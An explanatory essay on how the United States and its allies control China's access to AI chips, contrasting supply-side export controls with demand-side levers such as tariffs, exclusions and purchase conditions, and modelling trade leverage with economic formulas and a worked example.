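# Demand-side and supply-side levers in controlling access to advanced AI hardware

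## AI chips, who buys them and how exports are controlled

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan have added their own limits on the machines. These measures apply to sellers, but China is among the chip industry's largest customers, so a refused sale loses a supplier an order and gives the customer a reason to look elsewhere or build its own. Whether restricting supply is enough, and what governments could add by acting on demand, depends on who controls each stage of production, how much China buys, and how far American law reaches.

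### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H200 is one, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese counterpart. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images on screens. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), GPUs are useful for AI because the core of an AI model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a GPU can do many of the small operations this requires at once. Each of the matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017 could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have doubled their speed at 16-bit arithmetic about every 1.43 years.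 If that pace holds, a customer who can buy only today's best chip will, in three years, have one about a quarter as fast as the newest.

Nvidia, an American company, designs its accelerators and has other companies manufacture them. In 2025 it became the first vendor to sell more than $100 billion of chips in a year, according to the market-research firm Gartner (2026). AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, design accelerators too.

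AI chips are usually made in Taiwan. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, describe how chip design and manufacture gradually became separate businesses after Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) emerged in 1987 as the first contract manufacturer of other companies' designs. A new plant now costs on the order of $20 billion. Manufacturers also benefit from experience. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 in which unit cost fell by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. A latecomer such as China's SMIC, which also manufactures to order, has to catch up with rivals whose costs fall as they produce more.

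An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the type of memory used in those stacks. Memory has improved more slowly than processing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so each new generation of processors depends more on the three suppliers. SK Hynix's revenue rose 37 per cent in 2025, to $61 billion, which Gartner attributed to demand for HBM in AI servers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC also does much of this work, using a process called CoWoS, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts as an input alongside wafers and HBM.

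Chip factories rely on specialized equipment makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States sell machines that deposit and etch the layers of material. A stage like ASML's is a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that a customer they turn away cannot quickly find another. The chokepoints are divided among several countries.

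The finished accelerators go into servers, and fast links join the servers in a data centre so that thousands of chips can work on one model. China has firms at most of these stages, but their output is small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

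### Three markets, and China's place in each

The main buyers of AI chips are American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies use some of the capacity themselves and, apart from Meta, rent some of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies.

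Chinese companies, including large buyers such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, owned just over 5 per cent, and their share has been falling. The remaining share, roughly a quarter, belonged to the developer xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and governments and cloud firms in other countries.

China's share of AI computing power is slightly higher when counted by location rather than by owner. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two counts can differ because a company can own a data centre abroad.

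The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent overseas. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's quarter of the world total is about 5 million H100s, which implies a world stock near 20 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share from 5 to about 8 per cent, still below Google's.

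China accounts for a much larger share of spending on chipmaking equipment. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put spending in China at $49.3 billion in 2025, out of $135.1 billion worldwide. The regional figures below are SEMI's, as reported in Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Region | 2024, $ billion | Share | 2025, $ billion | Share |
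|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.55 | 42.3% | 49.31 | 36.5% |
| Taiwan | 16.56 | 14.1% | 31.50 | 23.3% |
| South Korea | 20.47 | 17.5% | 25.75 | 19.1% |
| North America | 13.69 | 11.7% | 10.89 | 8.1% |
| Japan | 7.83 | 6.7% | 9.52 | 7.0% |
| Rest of the world | 4.19 | 3.6% | 5.23 | 3.9% |
| Europe | 4.85 | 4.1% | 2.86 | 2.1% |

China's spending hardly changed, but its share fell by almost six percentage points in a year because spending in Taiwan nearly doubled as factories there expanded to make AI chips. Chinese chipmakers spent most of their money on mature-node capacity, meaning older processes (usually 28 nanometres and above) that make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and some on advanced capacity. The market has grown quickly since. SEMI (2026) counted $48.8 billion in worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as China spent in all of 2025.

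The third market is chips of every kind, from memory to the controller in a car window. It was worth $795.6 billion in 2025, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's statistical body. China is a very large customer because its factories put chips into so many of the world's electronic goods. But its purchases rose by 17.9 per cent in 2025, against 26.2 per cent for the world, so its share shrank. Its share shrank again over the following year. Sales in September 2026 were up 124.9 per cent on a year earlier in China and 146.8 per cent worldwide, according to the American industry association's figures in ПРАЙМ's *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026).

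A rule on accelerators therefore affects a customer with a small share of the market, while a rule on equipment affects the toolmakers' largest customer. The controls themselves hold down China's share of accelerator purchases, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese firms would buy without them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported from congressional disclosures that chip companies asked the US government for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Requests are not firm orders, but the number is large compared with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

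### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority over chips comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department handles weapons exports, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions.

BIS can require a licence based on the item, its recipient or its intended use. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number, which together with the destination determines whether an exporter needs a licence. The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not ship without a licence, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for items that would be used to make advanced chips in China, which it defined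 at the time as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and flash storage with 128 layers or more. BIS can also restrict the work of American people and firms, even when the goods involved are not American.

An exporter therefore checks the item, the destination, the recipient and the use before it ships. If any of them triggers a license requirement, it must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. BIS tells applicants in advance how it is likely to decide. Under a "presumption of denial" it will refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case, and under a "presumption of approval" it will approve unless it finds a strong reason to refuse. BIS can also attach conditions. For example, Epoch AI notes that an exporter of Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

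A licence does not guarantee that a sale will be completed. BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips in the disclosures, including 75,000 H200s for Alibaba and a similar number for ByteDance. Mathur found that these two companies' orders were still marked as not shipped.

How strict US chip export controls are depends on the technical thresholds that BIS sets. The 2022 threshold included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with slightly slower versions for Chinese customers, which BIS later judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSIS. In 2023, BIS replaced the exchange-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its area. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated a 23.6-fold gap between the best controlled chip and the best uncontrolled one, and calculated that more recent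 policy changes could reduce it to 3.54-fold.

Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, US export controls can also apply to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it is made with equipment that is. The US can therefore regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese designer, because the factory uses American tools. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip in the world.

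In practice, the United States still needs the cooperation of the governments whose firms control the other chokepoints, and according to CSIS, no ally has a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Allied export control systems grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items to its lists only by consensus among its members, which include Russia, and an addition can take up to three years. Allies can act on their own authority, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023, but their willingness and enforcement capacity vary. China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to build up its own economic weapons, including a counterpart to the Entity List and powers that extend beyond its borders.

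### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS required licences for sales of high-end AI chips to any entity in China and for American support of advanced chip production there.
- June 2023: the Netherlands imposed a licence requirement on chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled, and Japan took a similar step that year for 23 types of equipment.
- 17 October 2023: BIS extended the controls to less capable chips, more equipment and, in effect, 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.
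- 2 December 2024: BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule and restricted HBM.
- 13 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips and sorted countries into three groups, as described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).
- April 2025: BIS tightened controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and official Nvidia exports to China paused.
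- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- October 2025: Washington agreed to pause some technology restrictions for a year in return for renewed access to Chinese rare earths, as reported in The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI*.
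- December 2025: the US government rolled back part of its restrictions and began to approve sales of H200-class chips to Chinese companies.
- 16 November 2026: BIS released an interim rule that requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, restricts remote access (Chinese firms' renting of chips in data centres abroad) and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

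## What separates a supply-side lever from a demand-side lever

A supply-side lever changes what sellers may offer a target. Almost every control that the United States has adopted since October 2022 is of this kind, because it limits what companies may ship. A demand-side lever changes what buyers purchase, from whom and on what conditions, as when a rule forbids government agencies to buy a certain make of chip. The same government can use both, so the distinction depends on whose choices a measure changes rather than on who imposes it.

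China used both kinds of lever in 2023. In May it used a demand-side lever when its internet regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and barred Chinese companies in key infrastructure projects from buying Micron's chips. After the Netherlands announced export controls on chipmaking equipment in June, China used a supply-side lever by restricting its own exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. This lever was strong because China produced 98 per cent of the world's gallium in 2022, according to figures that Bown and Wang cite.

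Western governments also used both kinds of lever against Huawei. The United States, Britain, Australia, France and Sweden kept Huawei equipment out of their 5G mobile networks. In 2019, the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List to keep American chips and software out of its products.

The agency behind a measure does not determine whether the measure is supply-side or demand-side. BIS is an export-control agency, but its May 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips was meant to influence buyers.

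### Three jobs for a demand-side lever

Some demand-side levers are meant to create replacement demand, which is purchases by other customers that make up for sales lost in the restricted country. Bown and Wang cite a study, commissioned by the American industry association in 2020, which estimated that the US government would need to replace $49 billion of revenue if Chinese device makers stopped buying American chips. The association had an interest in a high figure, since its members were seeking subsidies. The US government was once a big enough customer to support much of the industry. Its military and space programmes bought about half of American integrated circuits in the early 1960s. Bown (2020) recounts in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* that the military's share of American chip shipments had fallen to 10 per cent by 1981. Any replacement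 on the scale of the Chinese market would have to come mostly from private companies.

In an exclusion, a government or a group of buyers refuses to buy from a named country or firm. The buyer loses little if other suppliers offer something similar. Huawei had 27.5 per cent of the world market for 5G base stations in 2019, but Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung together had 61 per cent, so a country that refused Huawei could still build a network. China could likewise exclude Micron without losing much because Samsung and SK Hynix sell largely interchangeable memory. Bown and Wang say the ban gave the two Korean companies an implied preference in China, which set South Korea's interests against those of the United States.

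A buyer can also make a purchase conditional on the seller doing something besides delivering the goods. In 2018, for example, the US Trade Representative alleged that China made foreign companies form joint ventures and hand over technology in return for access to its market. Such a condition works only if the seller wants the order badly enough to accept it.

Sellers' governments can set conditions too. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, the Trump administration considered requiring anyone who ordered 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300-class chips to invest in American AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted similar terms, agreeing to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar it spent on its own facilities. These terms change the buyer's plans, but they are supply-side levers because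 they work by limiting what Nvidia may offer.

### What a buyer's refusal does to China

A refusal to buy Chinese goods affects China as a seller but does not stop it from buying chips. If every American and European company gave up Chinese chips, Nvidia could still ship H200s to Alibaba under the same licence. Only the companies able to supply a chip, or the governments that regulate them, can withhold it. A demand-side lever therefore cannot deny China a chip by itself, but it can support sellers that are already withholding chips or weaken China's own chip firms.

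Replacement demand supports a denial because suppliers that can sell to other buyers lose less by complying, so they have less reason to lobby against the rule or look for ways around it. The threat of refusing imports can also put pressure on third countries. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia served Chinese customers, an American import restriction would give Malaysia's government a reason to police it, though the restriction itself would not remove any chips.

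Excluding Chinese firms from a market weakens them by cutting their income and output, and lower output slows the fall in unit costs that comes with experience. The effect should be greatest in mature-node chips, because Chinese factories built on such a large scale need customers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity in these and other commodity chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half of the world total.

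But domestic demand and state support cushion Chinese firms against the loss of foreign orders. Chinese buyers have been switching to domestic chips as a hedge against further controls, and this import substitution can fill some of the capacity that foreign customers avoid. Bown and Wang cite an OECD study which found that government support for the chipmaker SMIC over five years exceeded 30 per cent of its annual revenue. A company with that much support can survive a loss of orders that would ruin a private competitor.

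Excluding Chinese products has even less effect in AI accelerators, because Huawei still makes so few compared with Nvidia that foreign buyers have few Chinese ones to refuse.

Buying less from China can also protect the buyer. In 2023 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, argued that if the United States and its allies avoided overdependence on Chinese chips, Beijing would lose a means of coercing them. This is a good reason to exclude Chinese chips even where doing so does Chinese firms little damage, but it does not affect which chips China can obtain.

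### Five hard cases

A tariff on Chinese chips is a demand-side lever. Importers pay it, so some switch to other suppliers, but it does not restrict what China can buy. After the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff in 2018, the volume of its chip imports from China fell by roughly half in three years, according to Bown and Wang.

A government's 25 per cent share of permitted sales resembles a tariff, but it is a supply-side lever because it is a condition of the seller's permission to export. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that President Trump tied approval of H200 sales to China to a 25 per cent fee. If the share comes out of the sale price, a company that wants to keep $100 has to charge about $133. The Chinese customer's alternatives determine how much of the extra $33 it pays. A high enough fee could therefore reduce Chinese purchases without the government refusing any licences.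 The fee also gives the government a financial interest in granting them.

A subsidy for a domestic chip factory can be both a supply-side and a demand-side lever, because a chipmaker sells chips and buys machines. In the chip market, the subsidy acts on a seller by changing where the company builds and what it can afford to charge. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion over five years for this purpose. The money alone does not restrict China's access to chips, but the Commerce Department barred recipients from using it to benefit "foreign countries of concern", including China. That condition was a supply-side lever in the strict sense, because it limited what TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could do with their Chinese plants if they wanted American funds.

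In the equipment market, the same subsidy adds to demand. A new factory in Arizona has to order machines, and its orders can replace some of those that toolmakers lose in China. American toolmakers also depended on foreign orders in 1985, when they opposed a trade complaint that American chipmakers had filed against Japan. Bown quotes an industry official who said that only Japanese orders were keeping American equipment firms alive.

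A rule that puts home customers first limits sellers, so it is a supply-side lever, but its effect depends on demand at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), published in the Federal Register, moved licences for certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a seller has shipped a million units to American customers, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule doesn't require American companies to buy anything, but their purchases raise the limit. Once they move on to a newer model, the limit for the old one stops rising.

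The GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority for chips, passed the Senate in October 2025. Congress later dropped it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, Newsmax reported. A priority rule makes the most difference when chips are scarce, because when there are enough for everyone, sellers can serve American customers first and still fill every Chinese order their licences allow.

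A licence that restricts which customers a foreign data centre can serve is the hardest case to classify as supply-side or demand-side. A data centre in Malaysia buys chips and sells computing power. Until November 2026, it seemed that a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could lawfully rent them there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that demand fell in China as it rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

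The new rule requires a licence if a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s to companies based in China or other countries under US arms restrictions. The exact threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed sellers to ship more than twice that amount to any one customer each year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

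This restriction is a supply-side lever in the market for computing power, because it changes what the data centre may offer Chinese customers. In the market for chips, it works as a condition of sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers fall under the restriction, and that a refusal to answer is a warning sign they must resolve before shipping. The condition still applies after delivery. According to National Law Review, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later changes whom it serves.

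The rule may also affect what data centres buy. An operator with many Chinese customers has a new reason to prefer chips outside BIS's reach, if it can find good enough ones. A supply-side lever can therefore push demand towards the rival's products, and this rule does so most among the operators it is meant to constrain.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had called for a law extending its authority to remote access, and that Congress never passed one. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered such rentals. If a court disagrees, the United States would still control the sale of the chips but might lose control over which customers the data centre later rents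 them to.

### Why US policy moved from buyers to sellers

In the 1980s the American chip industry asked its government to influence demand through tariffs on Japanese chips and a larger share of purchases in Japan. The 1986 US–Japan agreement gave the industry a sales target. After 2018 the US government relied increasingly on export controls, which the industry opposed. Bown attributes this shift to changes in the industry between the two periods.

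The United States' share of world chip imports fell from 27 per cent in 1995 to 5 per cent in 2019, while China's rose from 1 to 23 per cent as the assembly of phones and computers moved there. An American tariff now affected only a small part of the trade, and many of the chips that American companies designed never entered the United States. Bown concludes that 1980s-style tariffs had become "mostly ineffective".

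American companies remained major suppliers of two inputs that chipmakers everywhere needed. Three US-based companies supplied about 85 per cent of chip-design software, and three Californian companies had more than 40 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Less than 15 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity was in the United States, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea could not easily do without American tools.

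The US government took two attempts to find a strong lever against Huawei. Its 2019 controls stopped American companies from selling chips to Huawei, but Huawei could still buy from Taiwan and South Korea. Chips shipped from the United States made up only 5 per cent of China's chip imports. According to an industry report, only three of the more than 50 chip components in a competitive 5G network might be hard to find outside the United States. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to chipmaking equipment, using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to make companies such as TSMC choose between using American tools and filling Huawei's orders.

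Bown's account explains well why the government settled on equipment, but it explains the move away from demand less fully, because the purpose of policy had also changed. In the 1980s the United States wanted its companies to sell more chips, whereas in 2019 it wanted to keep chips from a particular customer. No tariff could have done that, even if the United States had still taken 27 per cent of world imports. It also continued to use demand-side levers, imposing tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and keeping Huawei out of its networks.

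Import figures also understate American influence over demand because they count chips by where they arrive. A chip shipped to China for assembly into an iPhone counts as a Chinese import, even though Apple chose it.

AI accelerators are a harder test of Bown's explanation, since Bown's figures cover chips of all kinds and end in 2019. Demand for accelerators has not moved to Asia, since the main buyers are American. If the location of demand decided which lever a government uses, the United States would have gone back to acting on buyers. Bown's explanation can therefore hold for accelerators only if it depends mainly on control of design and equipment.

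Export controls depend on American and allied companies controlling stages of production that China cannot soon replace. Huawei's small output suggests that they still do. Toolmakers already feared in 2020 that chipmakers would learn to manage without American tools, and if that happened, the controls would lose much of their force.

American purchasing power probably gives the United States little hold over Chinese accelerator makers today, because Google and Microsoft have no orders with Huawei to withdraw. That hold would grow if Huawei began to sell widely in markets that American companies supply or influence.

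American buyers have leverage over the allied companies that make and equip their accelerators, such as SK Hynix, whose recent growth came from memory for AI servers. Large American buyers could give a memory maker the kind of choice that BIS gave TSMC in 2020, but with their orders at stake instead of access to American tools. That would be a demand-side lever in support of a denial. Competing buyers would all have to write the same condition into their contracts, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

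## When a seller has leverage over a buyer, and when the buyer has it

SK Hynix and a large American cloud company can each threaten to stop trading with the other, and the one that would lose less has leverage. Which one would lose less depends largely on whether the seller has other customers waiting and whether the buyer has other suppliers.

### The cost of losing a trade

The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, written in 1941 and 1942 and published in 1945. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), he was responding to Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the war. A government can stop its country's exports and imports, and the threat of doing so gives it power over any country that gains a great deal from that trade and cannot easily replace it. A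 large country can build this power by steering trade towards smaller partners, because the same shipments make up a much bigger share of their economies.

Buyers, like sellers, can use trade as leverage. The economist David Yang gives the example of China, which banned Norwegian salmon for nearly a decade after the dissident Liu Xiaobo received the Nobel Peace Prize (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025).

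Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated the end of all trade between each pair of 80 economies (3,160 pairs) to estimate what each country would lose. They let companies redirect part of the lost trade to partners they already had. If δ is the share of banned trade that continues through evasion, and τ is the share of the remainder that cannot be redirected, then τ(1 − δ) of the original trade disappears. For example, if a tenth evades the ban and half of the rest cannot be redirected, 45 per cent disappears. They then calculated how far the missing inputs would reduce production elsewhere. They measure power by comparing the two countries' losses, each as a share of that country's economic activity.

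In the median pair of countries, one country's loss from ending trade was more than four times the other's. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if they stopped trading with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less in either case. The United States had the stronger position against all 79 of its partners, including China, even though it buys far more from China than it sells there. Trade deficits had almost no effect on the results, but the size of a country's economy had a large effect because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy.

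These results do not settle who has more leverage in the chip trade, because they describe the end of all trade between two countries and divide each economy into only 50 industries. The model also applies the same τ to a buyer's lost supplies and a seller's lost sales. But during a chip shortage, a seller may replace a customer almost at once, while the customer needs years to replace the seller.

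In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman identified two kinds of power that a government can have over the networks that trade passes through. As *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, summarises them, a government with authority over a central point in a network can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) or learn from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Export licences provide both, because BIS can refuse an application and learns from each one which Chinese company wants which chips.

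*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises this kind of account for explaining a target's response by its position in the network and leaving out its internal politics. Two countries might depend equally on American chips, yet one might make concessions while the other spends heavily on its own chip industry.

### Two formal measures of power

Clayton and colleagues define power as the ability to make a government or company do something it would not otherwise do. In simplified notation, let V₁ be what the target has if the trade continues, V₀ what it has if the trade stops, and C the cost to it of meeting the demand. The target will agree only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing, which means V₁ − C must be at least V₀. The most it will give up is therefore V₁ − V₀. A country that has 100 with the trade and 70 without it will accept a demand that costs it up to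 30. A threat that lowers V₀ or a reward that raises V₁ increases that limit.

A threat not to sell is strongest when the buyer has no close substitute. Clayton and colleagues cite ASML's machines, which give the West power over China only as long as China cannot buy or build something similar. A threat not to buy is strongest when the seller has few other customers and would have to cut its prices sharply to attract them. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas have been less effective because China and India buy so much of both.

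Even a severe threat can fail if it asks for too much. If the United States asked China to give up its own chip industry, the cost to China could exceed everything it gains from buying American chips. But denying China chips does not require China to agree to anything. The denial works only if China cannot get the computing power elsewhere, so the United States mainly needs leverage over the foreign companies that could supply China instead.

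Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, compare the losses on both sides. If country n loses access to a particular good from country i, it loses about (1/θ + 1 − ω) × sₙᵢ, where sₙᵢ is the good's share of country n's spending on traded goods. The trade elasticity θ is high when buyers can switch easily between countries' versions of the good, so 1/θ reflects how hard the good is to replace. The remainder, 1 − ω, reflects money the importer has already invested in using the good, such as a data centre built around one chip. If θ were 4 and 1 − ω were 0.5, a country that lost a good accounting for 2 per cent of its spending on traded goods would lose 1.5 per cent.

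Country i's power over country n is then, with a sum over K sectors:

Δₙᵢ = (1/2K) × Σ (1/θ + 1 − ω) × (sₙᵢ − sᵢₙ)

Country A has power over country B when B depends more on A's exports than A depends on B's, especially for goods that are hard to replace. The 2 in the formula comes from the model's assumption that the two governments bargain and split equally what they save by avoiding a break.

The formula counts only imports, because Liu and Yang find that losing a customer does little harm to a competitive seller. Such a seller was only just covering its costs, and it saves the running costs of the goods it no longer makes. In their model, the loss grows with the square of the share of output the seller loses. If half of a seller's costs are investments it has already made, its loss equals about 0.1 per cent of its planned revenue when its sales fall by 5 per cent, and 2 per cent when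 they fall by 20 per cent.

Liu and Yang tested their predictions on two decades of trade data and a database of 19 million diplomatic events. Countries negotiated more when the gap in their dependence on imports from each other grew, and import dependence predicted negotiation better than dependence on export markets did. But negotiating does not mean that either side made concessions, and the study's sectors are so broad that chips and washing machines fall in the same one. Bhattathiripad and Veetil also object that a shortage in Liu and Yang's model cannot spread from one industry to the next.

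For chips, a bigger problem is the assumption that sellers are competitive. A company that dominates its market can charge well above its costs, so it loses more when a sale falls through.

### Elasticity and the power to set prices

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to a change in price. If a 1 per cent price rise leads buyers to purchase 2 per cent less, the elasticity of demand is 2. If it leads sellers to supply 2 per cent more, the elasticity of supply is 2.

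A sole seller has to lower its price to sell more, and the lower price applies to everything it sells. With an elasticity of demand ε, selling 1 per cent more requires a price about 1/ε per cent lower, so an extra unit sold at price P adds only P − P/ε to revenue. The seller makes the most profit by expanding until this equals the cost c of making the unit, which gives:

(P − c)/P = 1/ε

The seller's margin as a share of the price is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, the margin is half the price, and at 5 it is a fifth.

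A sole buyer faces the reverse problem, because buying more raises the price of everything it buys. With an elasticity of supply η, an extra unit costs it P + P/η. The buyer gains most by stopping when this equals the unit's value to it, v, which gives:

(v − P)/P = 1/η

The buyer's gain on the last unit it buys, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity of supply. If the elasticity is 2, the unit is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than the price it pays.

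China shares every market in the chip industry with other buyers. This limits its power, because when a large buyer holds back and the price falls, the others purchase more. If a buyer's market share is m, the elasticity of supply it faces is (η + (1 − m)ε)/m, where η is the elasticity of total supply and ε is the elasticity of the other buyers' demand. If, for illustration, both are 1, the last unit a sole buyer purchases is worth 100 per cent more to it than the price. The gap would be 22 per cent for a buyer with 36.5 per cent of the market, China's share of equipment spending in 2025, and less than 3 per cent for a buyer with 5 per cent, roughly China's share of AI computing power. The true elasticities are probably different, but China should have much more power as a buyer of equipment than as a buyer of accelerators. It has this much power over equipment sellers only if its chipmakers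 act as a single customer.

The elasticities of demand and supply usually rise with time. When a chip first becomes expensive or unavailable, a buyer still has software and staff that depend on it. Over several years, the buyer can redesign its systems, and new suppliers can enter the market. A seller with a specialised factory also has few options at first, so it may keep producing at a low price. Later it can convert the factory, find other customers or build less capacity.

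Clayton and colleagues point out that leverage can weaken before anyone carries out a threat, because companies move production home when they expect one. Promised rewards weaken leverage less, since a target that never receives them is no worse off than before.

The seller's rule also changes what Liu and Yang's model implies for chips. A company whose margin is half the price loses that half on every sale it cannot replace. When its customers have fewer alternatives, a refusal hurts them more, but it also costs the company more profit.

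A high price also reduces the seller's leverage, because the buyer then has less to lose if the trade ends. The US government's fee on H200 sales has the same effect if Chinese customers pay part of it.

### A worked example with queues and substitutes

In a hypothetical example, a company makes 100 chips a year, each costing $4,000 to make and selling for $10,000. It sells 20 of them to buyers in another country until its own government bans those sales. Each chip is worth $16,000 to those buyers, who at first have no substitute, so they lose $6,000 per chip, or $120,000 a year.

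Suppose other customers are waiting to buy 30 more chips at the same price. If the restricted country refuses to buy the 20 chips, the company can sell them to those customers and lose nothing, so the seller has all the leverage.

If no other buyers are waiting, the company loses $200,000 of revenue but saves $80,000 by making fewer chips, so its profit falls by $120,000. The buyers lose the same amount, so neither side has leverage. If the company had already made the 20 chips and could not sell them elsewhere, it would lose the full $200,000, and the buyers would have leverage. It could offer a discount to attract new customers, but it would then probably have to charge less for its other 80 chips too.

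Suppose the ban lasts five years. The restricted country's own industry makes five equivalent chips in the second year and five more in each following year. The last column of the table assumes that the queue of 30 lasts two years and then disappears as other manufacturers expand.

| Year | Chips made by the buyer's own industry | Buyer's loss | Seller's loss, no queue | Seller's loss, queue for two years |
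|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 5 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| 3 | 10 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | 15 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 5 | 20 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | | $300,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 |

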